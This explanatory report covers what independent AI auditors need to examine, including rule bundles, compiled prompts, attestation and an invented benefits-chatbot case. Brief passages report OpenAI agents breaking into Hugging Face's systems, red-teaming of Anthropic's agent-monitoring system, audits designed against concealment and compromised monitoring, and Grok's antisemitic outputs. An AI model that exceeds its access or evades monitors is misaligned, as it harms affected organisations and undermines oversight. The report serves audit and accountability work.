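# What an independent AI auditor must be able to obtain: rules, compiled instructions, logs, vendor safety documents and replay

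## What runs when an AI product answers, and what an auditor can see of it

An AI audit systematically examines an AI system, or the company behind it, against a standard, such as a law, a contract or the company's own published policy. The auditor is a person or body independent of the companies under examination. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that in voluntary audits of the leading proprietary systems, auditors had mostly sent inputs to the system and studied the outputs.

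Testing of this sort can establish that a product misbehaves, but it is much less able to show why, because a model seldom answers a user on its own. Other software runs before and after it, and more than one company controls that software. The vendor is the company that supplies the model or another component, and the deployer is the organisation that builds that component into a product and runs it.

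### One request, step by step

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, is a useful example because its makers have published how it works. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the autumn 2025 pilot, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds engineering detail. The Government Digital Service is the deployer. Anthropic supplied the model (Claude Sonnet 4 in the pilot), and Amazon Web Services hosts the model.

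When a user types a question, the deployer's code first searches it for anything shaped like a phone number, email address or card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. A question that passes is saved in a database. A language model then sorts it into one of several fixed categories, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer, and the category determines what happens next. For a question that the guidance can answer, the software searches an index of roughly 700,000 chunks of GOV.UK pages for passages close to it in meaning. The model drafts an answer from those passages and the system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. Another language-model check covers the draft's tone, its quality and any advice in it, and only a draft that passes reaches the user.

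A language model runs at three points, so an auditor told that "the model got it wrong" would need to know whether the fault was in the classification, the draft or the check. By DSIT's account, the question enters the database only after it has passed the personal-data check, so a message that fails the check may leave no text there for an auditor to find. That gap was small when the pilot had at most 2,000 users, but in May 2026 the service opened to everyone on the GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users according to Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

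The filters in GOV.UK Chat belong to the deployer. Many products also have a vendor safety layer, which is a component that blocks, rewrites or reroutes inputs or outputs, or a restraint trained into the model. Many also give the model tools, which are programs it can call to look something up or take an action. GOV.UK Chat searches public guidance, whereas a chatbot with tools might open the user's own case file.

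Any of these parts can change while the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem configuration drift. If someone relaxes a filter threshold, enables a tool or sends some users to a different model after an audit, the audit no longer describes the current system.

### Many possible sources for one bad reply

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the first complaints as hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and the company opened an investigation only late in the month. It found three separate bugs, which InfoQ (2025) places in the underlying infrastructure, the routing logic or the compilation pipelines. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that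 engineers had identified the root causes. Anthropic needed more than a month from the first complaints to find the bugs, even with full access to its own systems, and an outsider with only a chat window would have had little chance of finding them.

That fault occurred inside one company. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that when several companies run the layers, each can generally see only the part it manages. They describe a hypothetical workplace support chatbot in which no single part is obviously broken. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed. A database supplies recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, another company's model writes a crisis response, and the passing complaint ends up as a formal report. An auditor who checked each part separately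 might pass them all.

One proposed remedy is to attach to every answer a record that *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) calls a *route receipt*. Users would see a short label such as "fallback occurred" or "safety restriction applied". Developers would also see which model answered. Auditors would get the fullest version, including which fields the company had hidden from everyone else and why.

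### An invented case: the benefits chatbot

In this invented case, a city offers help with rent to households below an income limit, and on 1 March it raises the limit from $2,000 a month to $2,400. A deployer built the city's benefits chatbot on a vendor's model. On 9 March a tenant writes that she earns $2,200 a month and that her partner moved out after threatening her, and asks whether she qualifies. She does qualify, but the chatbot tells her that she is not eligible.

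At least five things could have gone wrong, and a different piece of evidence would expose each.

1. The written rule was wrong. Nobody at the deployer had changed the $2,000. The rule bundle would expose this: the versioned package of written rules that steer the system, such as system prompts, policy files, blocklists and thresholds.
2. An old version was still live. The deployer corrected the rule on time, but one server went on using February's text. Here the rule bundle would mislead, because it looks right. The auditor needs the compiled instruction set, the form in which the rules actually run (the fully assembled prompt, for example), to compare with it.
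3. The vendor's filter interfered. It removed the sentence about the threat, and with it the news that the partner had left, so the model counted his wages from the city's file. The vendor's documents on its safety layers would establish that the filter can do this, and a record of its action on 9 March would establish that it did.
4. The model itself erred. The right limit, the whole message and the right data all reached it, and it still produced the wrong answer. The evidence is the inference log, the record of what went into the system, what it did and what came out for each request. A replay environment, an isolated copy of the system in which the auditor can run the event again, would help to establish how often the error recurs.
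5. The database lookup failed. The query for her tenancy record timed out, and the software passed the empty result to the model as "no tenancy found". An inference log would expose this too, provided that it covers tool calls and their errors.

"Rule bundle" and "compiled instruction set" are working terms, since the literature has no settled names for these things.

A tester could learn a fair amount from the chat window alone. By varying the income, they could find where the answer changes. If it changes at $2,000, the limit is wrong somewhere, though either a bad rule or an old version could be the cause. The tester could also replace the sentence about the threat with "he moved out in January". If the answer is then correct, the cause could be the filter or a model that handles distressing text badly.

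A later test may not reproduce the failure. A lookup that timed out on 9 March may succeed on the 20th, the old server may have restarted since, and a model can give different answers to the same text. The tester also lacks the tenant's file, so the test runs a different lookup.

### What the kinds of access open up

The standard terms for an auditor's access come largely from Casper and colleagues. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal computations, and can train the model further. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to each word. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. This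 can range from a short public summary to the complete development records.

For the benefits chatbot, complete white-box access to the vendor's model would help investigate only one of the five suspected causes, the model itself. The wrong rule, the old version, the filter and the failed lookup all lie outside the weights, so it is misleading here to read the colour names as a ranking with white at the top. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments suggesting that more access can bring diminishing returns even for questions about the model. Most of what the tenant's auditor needs falls under outside-the-box access, if that term can cover the records of single requests.

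*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a reasonable case for starting with black-box access. It treats this access as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and still works when the developer changes the model's design. Documents can describe a system other than the one that runs, as the old version does in the tenant's case. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that a black-box auditor cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

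The evidence shows that black-box tests are good for finding out whether an AI product behaves a certain way, but poor for finding out why.

They also describe the system as it is on the day of the test, and only if the auditor is connected to the same configuration the public uses.

Access to an AI system depends mostly on who is asking for it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) summarizes the usual arrangement: a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have either. Outside researchers, civil society groups and users have black-box access. The tenant, and any charity that takes up her complaint, would start with black-box access.

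### Routine audits, investigations and the question of consent

A routine audit checks whether a system or company meets a standard in general. The auditor can choose samples, test the current version and come back next quarter. An investigation after an incident is meant to establish why one past event happened, and it depends on whatever evidence has survived.

Both kinds took place at leading AI companies in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned pilot in March, in which one staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems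 of the AI company Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues argue that standing arrangements would speed up such investigations because the access terms would already exist and the evaluators would know the systems.

In both cases the auditors were there because the company had agreed to it. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access, but the company still negotiates the scope and can refuse a request. By contrast, a court or regulator with the power to compel evidence can demand it even if the company objects. A legal duty to undergo an audit falls somewhere between. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance, but that requirement does not by itself determine which files the auditor may open.

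The tenant's auditor would need more than one agreement. The deployer can hand over its rules and its own logs, but the city holds the tenancy database, and the vendor may be the only one that knows what its filter did.

### AI Assurance Levels

When access varies this much, readers of an audit need a way to tell how far they can rely on its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. Fortune (2026) reported that the proposal appeared in January 2026 alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute. AVERI does not mainly intend to conduct audits itself, though Brundage mentions plans for pilots in *The Launch of AVERI*.

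| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions; safety classifiers on or off; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; incident history; staff interviews | Problems in unsampled systems; long-running concealment |
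| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new evasion techniques |

The levels also differ in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. At AAL-2 the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on direct evidence and checks that the model under examination is the one in public use. AAL-4 is supposed to hold up even against a company that is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.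 Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year at the top two levels.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar-looking scale, AL1 to AL3, to describe the model access and information an evaluator receives. An AAL instead describes how much confidence the resulting conclusion deserves.

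The AALs only partly fit the tenant's case. Even at AAL-1, an auditor can switch off the vendor's safety classifiers, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Sending the tenant's message with the filter on and then off would directly test whether the filter was at fault. But the scale rates the company that builds the model, so even a flawless AAL-4 audit of the vendor could leave the deployer's old server unexamined. A single complete log entry might resolve the question of the failed lookup in an afternoon.

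The practice of wording a conclusion to match the access behind it does carry over. With only the chat window, the tenant's auditor could write that the chatbot applied a limit of about $2,000 on the days of testing. With the rule bundle, the auditor could add that the deployer's written limit on 9 March was $2,400. The auditor could write that the chatbot was still running February's rule when it turned the tenant away only with the compiled instruction set from the server that handled the tenant's request.

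## Rule bundles: reading the written rules directly

If the deployer has handed over the right files, an auditor can look up the benefits chatbot's income limit in a minute instead of spending a day typing in incomes to work it out. Providing the right files can be hard because the rules of an AI product are seldom all in one document. Some may be in the system prompt, some in configuration files, and some in a table that the city's staff edit through a web form.

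### What a complete bundle contains

For the benefits chatbot, a complete bundle would look something like this.

| Part | Example | What an auditor could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | One for each model in the product, including any model that sorts questions or checks drafts | Instructions to the models the user never sees |
| Policy files | An income limit of $2,400 for help with rent | The rule itself |
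| Blocklists | Words that stop a message | Why some users get no answer |
| Thresholds | Refer the case to a caseworker if the classifier is less than 80% sure | Why two similar messages took different routes |
| Precedence | The policy file overrides the prompt | Which of two conflicting rules won |
| Exceptions | A second city uses the same chatbot but ignores a partner's income | Rules for one customer or country only |
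| Version history | $2,000 until the end of February, $2,400 from 1 March | The rule on the day of the incident |
| Approvals | The official who signed off the new limit, and when | Whether anyone decided on the rule at all |

An auditor who asks only for "the system prompt" gets part of the top row, and even that may not exist as a single file. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) reviewed the system prompts of three coding agents (AI programs that write and edit software): Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from separate pieces, and settings called feature flags determine which pieces are included. Mason had to write a program to assemble them with every flag switched on, which produced a 245-line prompt that many users may never have had. An auditor of such a system needs the flag settings as well as the text.

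Precedence and approvals are probably the parts most often missing, since a company may never have written them down. All three prompts Mason studied draw on several sources of authority, such as system instructions, configuration files and user messages, without fully specifying which one takes precedence.

### How one policy engine packs its rules

Some software already delivers rules in a form that an auditor could use. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a policy engine, a program that other software asks for decisions such as whether an employee may open a file. Its documentation, Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, describes a bundle as a compressed archive of policy files and data files. In that format, the benefits chatbot's eligibility rules might look like this:

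```
.manifest
.signatures.json
benefits/eligibility.rego
benefits/limits/data.json
```

The `.rego` file holds the logic and `data.json` holds the numbers. The manifest describes the bundle:

```
{
  "revision": "4be1c07",
  "roots": ["benefits"],
  "metadata": {"approved_by": "head of benefits policy"}
}
```

The revision identifies the bundle's version. In the documentation's example it is the fingerprint of a commit in Git, a version-control system, so an auditor could trace it to the person who made the change. The roots are the parts of the rule set that this bundle controls. Rules outside them can come from elsewhere, so the auditor should ask what else the server loads. The optional metadata field can hold anything, including an approver's name, but OPA does not require that name.

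The signature file contains a signed list of the files in the bundle, with a hash for each. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. When a signed bundle arrives, OPA checks the signature against a key it already holds, checks that the list matches the files in the bundle, and recomputes every hash. If any check fails, OPA keeps enforcing the old bundle and reports the failure. One possible reason the tenant ran into February's limit on 9 March is that the deployer sent out a correct new bundle and one server rejected it.

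A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the files since someone with the signing key signed them. It is weaker evidence of when the files were signed or who signed them, because OPA ignores the time and issuer fields when it verifies a bundle. It doesn't show whether the rules are good, and an auditor needs other evidence to prove that a particular server was running them.

Two details of the format could mislead an auditor who skipped the manual. OPA loads JSON and YAML data only from files named `data.json` or `data.yaml`, so a limit in a file called `rent_limits.json` would have no effect, however official it looked. OPA also accepts delta bundles, which contain only changes to the data. The deployer could have raised the limit with a one-line patch:

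```
{"op": "replace", "path": "/benefits/limits/rent", "value": 2400}
```

An auditor who received the last full bundle but not the patch would wrongly report that the limit was still $2,000. The request has to cover the last full bundle and every later delta, in order.

OPA's format suits rules that a machine can evaluate exactly. A deployer could also store a system prompt in an OPA bundle, and the hash would protect it just as well. But OPA would only deliver the prompt, and the model would still have to follow it.

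### A review from inventory to version changes

The reviewer first splits the text into separate rules and labels each one. Mason split Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks and recorded each block's subject, its scope, its level in the system, and whether it was a command, a prohibition, advice or plain information. For the benefits chatbot, "the limit is $2,400" is information about rent, and "never discuss pending appeals" is a prohibition that covers every subject.

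Once the rules are listed, the reviewer can work out which one takes precedence when two apply. In code, the order of the conditions may determine this. With separate bundles, OPA does not guarantee which loads first, and a conflict between them can put it into an error state. For a language model, the reviewer may have to find out by experiment. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to build the test cases. A language model takes one instruction and writes up to four more, so that obeying any one of them means breaking the rest. Each instruction comes with a check of whether the answer obeyed it. An auditor with a copy of the benefits chatbot could do the same by putting one income limit in the prompt and a different one in the policy file.

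Any rule could in principle clash with any other, so for 56 blocks and five kinds of problem, Mason counts about 15,680 possible checks. Most of the pairs are unrelated, and discarding them left 100 to 200 worth examining. These contained 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions between one part of the prompt, which required the model to always use a to-do-list tool, and the instructions for saving and submitting code, which prohibited using it. Another 13 were restrictions repeated in two or three places in slightly different words. These do no harm while they agree, but someone may later edit one copy and forget the others.

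By Mason's count, a mechanical check could have caught 20 of the 21 problems. The exception was a gap between two rules, one restricting the file-editing tools in planning mode and a general one forbidding use of the command line for file operations. The count is somewhat uncertain because Mason labelled the problems by hand, no second person labelled them, and the same labels were used as both the result and the answer key.

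Mason also asked a series of language models to read the three prompts and note anything interesting. They produced 152 findings for about 27 cents, which any auditor could afford. But Mason acknowledged in an October 2026 correction that nobody had recorded a verdict on each finding, so the share that a human reviewer would confirm is unknown.

The reviewer should also look for rules that can never take effect. If the chatbot's code rejects everyone with an income above $2,000 before it checks whether to refer incomes between $2,000 and $2,400 to a caseworker, the referral never happens. In Gemini CLI, users could save preferences, but when a conversation grew too long, the software replaced it with a summary. The summary's required format had no field for saved preferences, so they disappeared even though each part worked as designed.

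Rules that are each reasonable can also have surprising effects in combination. In *What AI Can Tell You About Your Authorization Policies*, Windley used an AI assistant to audit a small demonstration set of document-access rules, telling it to explain the rules but not suggest changes. Windley asked what would happen if an employee stored a letter to the personnel department complaining about her manager. The manager could read the letter, though not edit it, and the employee could not prevent this. Documents in the system could carry a classification label, but no rule used it. Windley then asked what evidence would show that someone had intended the manager's access. The assistant listed comments, test cases, design documents and sign-off, none of which were in the files.

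To find rules that rarely trigger, the reviewer lists the condition on each rule and estimates how often real requests meet it. A rule for tenancies that began before 1995 may affect very few people. Ordinary testing is unlikely to have exercised it, which is a reason to read it closely.

The last step is to compare versions, and comparing the text alone can mislead. Between versions 2.1.50 and 2.1.71 of Claude Code, the share of the prompt devoted to tool definitions fell from 35% to 13%, but Anthropic had only moved those instructions to a separate field in the request to the model. In the same interval, a new section on memory appeared and took up a quarter of the prompt. Within a version, only the description of the user's environment, such as the date and the working folder, varied across 49 sessions that Mason recorded in March 2026. An auditor could therefore read each version once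 and name it in the findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when those conditions no longer hold, and a version number is about the simplest such condition.

### Why testing misses rare rules

Suppose that a rule fires on a share *p* of requests, and that a tester sends *n* requests drawn at random from the same mix that real users send. Each request misses the rule with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of meeting the rule at least once is therefore

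1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the rule fires on 1 request in 10,000 (*p* = 0.0001), the tester has only a 9.5% chance of triggering it with 1,000 queries and a 63% chance with 10,000. For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)^*n* must equal 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 queries.

A tester needs about 3/*p* random queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a fraction *p* of requests. A tester who sends 1,000 random queries and sees no fault can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that affect more than about 3 requests in 1,000.

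A rule that fires once in 10,000 requests can still affect many people. If each of the 563,000 registered users of the GOV.UK app asked its chatbot one question, the rule would fire about 56 times.

The calculation also underestimates the number of queries needed, because it assumes the tester will notice the rule whenever a query triggers it. If the rule noticeably changes the answer only one time in five, the tester needs about 150,000 queries instead of 30,000. And if the tester invents queries instead of sampling real ones, the triggering case may never appear.

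Someone reading the bundle doesn't have this problem. A narrow rule such as "if the tenancy began before 1995 and the household has a lodger, refuse" takes no longer to read than a rule that applies to everybody.

Targeted testing does far better than random testing, though. To find the income limit, a tester can ask about an income of $2,000, then about $1,000 or $3,000 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. If the limit is between $0 and $4,000 and the chatbot answers consistently, the tester can find the limit to the nearest dollar in about twelve questions. This works because anyone would expect a benefits system to have an income limit, but few people would think to ask about an old tenancy combined with a lodger.

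*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that reading code can show an analyst where a program treats some inputs as a special case, and so which inputs to test. A tester who has read the lodger rule needs one query that meets both conditions and a few that narrowly miss them. Without the rule, a tester who notices that two similar tenants get different answers learns little about why. The program might contain a special case for one of them, place them in different ordinary categories, or apply a rule that is very sensitive to small differences.

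### Grok in 2025: a few lines of text

A few lines in a system prompt can matter a lot, as they did for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can summon Grok by tagging it in a post, so its mistakes are public. xAI said that changes to Grok's instructions caused three incidents in 2025.

In February, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X found in its displayed reasoning an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that, according to an xAI engineer, an employee had made the change and the company had reverted it. Grok's answers on the subject were still softer afterwards than they had originally been, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), which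 suggests that xAI may also have been steering the model by other means, such as further training.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process, but it did not disclose what the change was. The wording that circulated came from Grok itself. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok's account is poor evidence, since language models often make things up. xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* quotes its stated aim of letting the public review "every prompt change".

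By July, outsiders could read Grok's published instructions. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added one telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and embraced the name "MechaHitler". The new instruction was an obvious possible cause, and Czopek's article of 10 July featured it prominently.

Two days later, xAI named different lines in its explanation. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI describes ablations (experiments that remove parts of the instructions to see what changes) that pointed to three lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's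 'horrific behavior'* adds that an update, live for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the "tell it like it is" line and did not find it. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and the public copy did not match what Grok had received. A careful reader of the published prompts could have spotted a suspicious line but still missed a line that xAI later blamed. The published line may also have contributed, but only xAI could run the experiments to find out.

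The published rules proved useful later. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported on the safety instructions in the same GitHub collection. These gave the highest priority to a ban on sexual material involving children, but also included an instruction to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. A reader can spot that tension without querying Grok. Reading the rules also avoids a test that would mean trying to produce images that are illegal in many countries.

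xAI's published rule files had not changed for two months when Ars Technica looked. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page on a site that tracks software projects, calls the collection "actively updated" but lists its last change as six months old. Nobody can tell from the files whether xAI left the rules unchanged during such a gap or stopped publishing its edits.

### Where reading falls short

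Kroll and colleagues doubt that reading code tells an auditor how a program will behave. Their best example is Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protected much of the internet's traffic. Anyone could read the code, experts had reviewed it, and good automated tools had scanned it, yet the flaw went unnoticed for two years. They add that a program's behaviour depends on its surroundings. The same program can behave differently on two machines if it checks the time or calls other software, as the tenant's failed database lookup illustrates. And when a system has learned its decision rule from data, the source code shows how it learned the rule but not what the rule is.

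Despite these limits, reading code has a great advantage because code "both describes and causes the computer's behavior", as Kroll and colleagues put it. If the deployer's software compares an income with $2,000, it will do so every time it runs that line, even if a reader misunderstands the program.

Rules in ordinary language lack this advantage, so the objection to reading them is stronger. A sentence in a system prompt is only one input to a model, whose output also depends on its training and the rest of the conversation. A model told to "be brief" may write one sentence or five paragraphs, and it may follow an instruction one day but overlook it the next.

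Gemini CLI's prompt contained a contradiction. It required a one-sentence explanation before every use of a tool, but it also required answers of fewer than three lines without "mechanical tool-use narration". On a job that needs several tools, the model can't obey both instructions, and it continues without an error message to show which one it dropped. Mason concedes that running the system is the only way to find out whether a contradiction in the written prompt produces bad behaviour.

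An auditor also can't count on the model to report conflicting instructions. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested whether models acknowledged conflicts in their instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six. In the rest, it generally just answered.

A harmless-looking instruction can also have effects that its wording doesn't suggest. "Keep it engaging" is ordinary advice for a social media account, and a reviewer reading Grok's prompt would probably have approved it. According to xAI, it helped push Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values. Reading the prompt can identify instructions that might be responsible, but it took experiments to find this effect.

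How much an auditor can learn from the benefits chatbot's written rules depends on whether code or the model applies the income limit. If the deployer's code compares the tenant's $2,200 with the limit and passes the model a yes or no, the policy file and the code are nearly enough to show what the system decides for a given income. If the prompt just contains the sentence "The limit is $2,400", the model makes the comparison, and the auditor can report only that the deployer wrote down the right number.

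An instruction that a model disregards is still evidence about the people who wrote it. The February line about Musk and Trump would have been worth finding even if Grok had ignored it, because it showed that someone at xAI wanted the chatbot to obey it.

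## Compiled instruction sets: checking that the rules read are the rules run

Even without the kind of hand copying xAI did with Grok's rules, written rules can differ from the running ones because other software processes them before they take effect. An auditor who has read the benefits chatbot's rule bundle therefore also needs the compiled instruction set that was running on 9 March, when the tenant asked her question.

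### Two routes from a written rule to a running one

Rules meant for a language model usually start as a template, which is text with gaps in it. The benefits chatbot might have this one:

```
You answer questions about help with rent in {city}.
The monthly income limit is ${rent_limit}.
{partner_rule}
```

When a message arrives, the deployer's code fills the gaps from the policy file and the customer's settings. It adds the conversation so far, any data it has looked up and descriptions of the tools, then sends the result to the vendor. The vendor's software typically inserts markers that separate the deployer's text from the user's, then splits everything into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word.

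Rules meant for ordinary software go through a compiler, a program that translates what people write into machine instructions. "Refuse if the income is above the limit" becomes a handful of steps that fetch two numbers, compare them, and jump to a different place in the program depending on the result. Open Policy Agent, the policy engine from the last section, can compile its policies into WebAssembly, a compact binary format that many other programs can run.

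A product can use both routes. The chatbot's compiled policy could determine whether the tenant qualifies, and a template could then supply the model's instructions for telling the tenant the result.

### What can change on the way

Even if every file in the bundle is right, the running form can differ from what a reader would expect.

- The order can change. If the code joins the rule files alphabetically, renaming a file moves its text, and a model may treat two conflicting instructions differently depending on which comes last.
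- A feature flag can leave a rule out. The deployer might have switched on the March rules for half its servers as a trial and forgotten the other half.
- A cache can be stale. To save time, a server may keep the assembled text in memory and go on using February's version for hours after the March files have reached its disk.
- One customer's settings can override the general rule. If the code loads the settings for the wrong city, the tenant gets another city's rules on partners' incomes.
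- The software can truncate the text, which means cutting it to fit.

Truncation is easy to overlook. Suppose the chatbot has room for 8,000 tokens, the conversation has reached 6,500 and the rules take up 2,000. The total is 8,500, so 500 tokens must be cut, and what the chatbot tells the tenant depends on which ones.

| What the software cuts | What might be in it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
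| The oldest part of the conversation | The tenant's statement that she earns $2,200 | The model guesses her income or asks again |
| The beginning of the whole text | The rule that the policy file overrides the prompt | The model picks between two limits |
| The end of the rules | A notice that the limit rose to $2,400 on 1 March | The model applies the $2,000 printed further up |

Cutting the end of the rules would produce the same wrong answer the tenant got, even on a server with the right files and no stale cache. It would also be very hard to detect from the chat window, because with 2,000 tokens of rules, the software cuts nothing until the conversation passes 6,000 tokens. A tester who asks the tenant's question in a fresh chat gets the correct limit every time.

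The auditor therefore needs the rule for cutting text as well as the size limit. Some software drops whole messages, and may remove 900 tokens when the text is only 500 over the limit. Some also reserves space for the reply. If this chatbot reserves 1,000 tokens, the overflow is 1,500 instead of 500. Current models accept far more than 8,000 tokens, but a deployer may set a low limit to save money, and a long case file can reach even a high limit.

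### Why the running form is hard to get

Reading the assembled prompt would be the simplest check, but the prompt may exist only in a server's memory for the few seconds a request lasts. If nobody saved it, the auditor has to rebuild it from the template, the flags, the customer's settings, the retrieved data and the conversation as they stood at that moment. A missing piece can make the reconstruction wrong without any sign of an error.

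Compiled code lasts longer but is hard to read. The compiler usually discards the comments and many of the names, so the income limit may appear only as an unlabelled 2400 among thousands of other numbers. Specialists can turn machine code back into something readable if the licence permits it, but this is slow.

Some of the parts also belong to other suppliers. The deployer can show an auditor the text it sent to the vendor, but not what the vendor's software then added or removed. Rules trained into the model's weights have no text to hand over.

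### Hashes, rebuilding and signatures

Comparing hashes is the easiest check. The auditor computes the hash of the policy file they reviewed, obtains the hash of the file on the server, and compares the two. With a good hash function, a match means the files are identical. A mismatch shows that the files differ but not how much, since an added space changes the hash as completely as a new income limit does.

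The auditor also has to know what the server hashed. If the server hashed the file on its disk while running an older copy from memory, a match doesn't show that the auditor has read the rules being run. Assembled prompts contain the user's words and perhaps today's date, so no two have the same hash. The auditor can instead hash the fixed parts separately and check the variable parts by eye.

Reproducible builds can connect a compiled program to the source code that the auditor read, which a matching hash alone doesn't do. The deployer publishes or hands over the source with the exact compiler version and settings, the auditor compiles it independently, and the two programs should be identical. This takes preparation, because compilers often record the time or a folder name in their output, which makes two builds of the same source differ.

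The idea carries over well to prompts. A model's answers vary, but the code that assembles its prompt is ordinary software, so the same template, settings and data should produce the same text every time. If the deployer saved the tenant's prompt, the auditor can rerun the assembly code and check whether it produces that prompt.

A reproducible build can miss a fault that the compiler adds. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler altered to add a secret way in whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. Whenever it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it added both alterations to that copy. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, and each new compiler built with the old one would still contain them. An auditor who rebuilds the benefits software with the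 deployer's compiler could therefore get a perfect match between two programs with the same hidden fault.

David A. Wheeler later worked out a defence: build the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build the same source again, and compare that second build with the suspect compiler. A match makes a hidden addition unlikely unless the second compiler has the same one. Few investigations of a benefits chatbot would run this test, and a template error is a much more likely explanation than a rigged compiler. Thompson's argument matters more when the auditor has reason to suspect the company.

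A signature proves that nobody has altered a release, but February's older bundle also has a valid signature. Unless the server rejects anything older than the latest release, it could keep running that bundle or return to it after a restart.

### Attestation: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Someone still has to find out what a distant server is actually running. Attestation addresses this with a signed statement, made by hardware or software, about exactly which program is running. Apple built a large working example for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 description of the design, it works like this:

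1. Apple enters measurements, which are essentially hashes, of all the code that runs on its servers in a public log. The log is append-only, so nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware allows only code that Apple has signed, and measures that code. Nobody can load more code while the server is running.
3. Before the user's phone sends a request, it checks the server's attested measurements against the public log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a match can read it.
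4. Apple publishes the software itself, and outside researchers can confirm that it matches the log and then look for faults in it.

This is much better than taking a company's word, because every phone does the comparison on every request. Apple points out that in an ordinary cloud service, researchers usually can't get the full software, and even if they could, they would have no general way to confirm that the live servers run it.

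The design has limits that would matter to an auditor. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging software to publish it, so the program that produced a recent answer may not be available yet. Apple publishes every program in binary form but only a subset of the security-critical source code. Researchers have to study machine code for the rest, though Apple gives them tools that simulate a server on a Mac.

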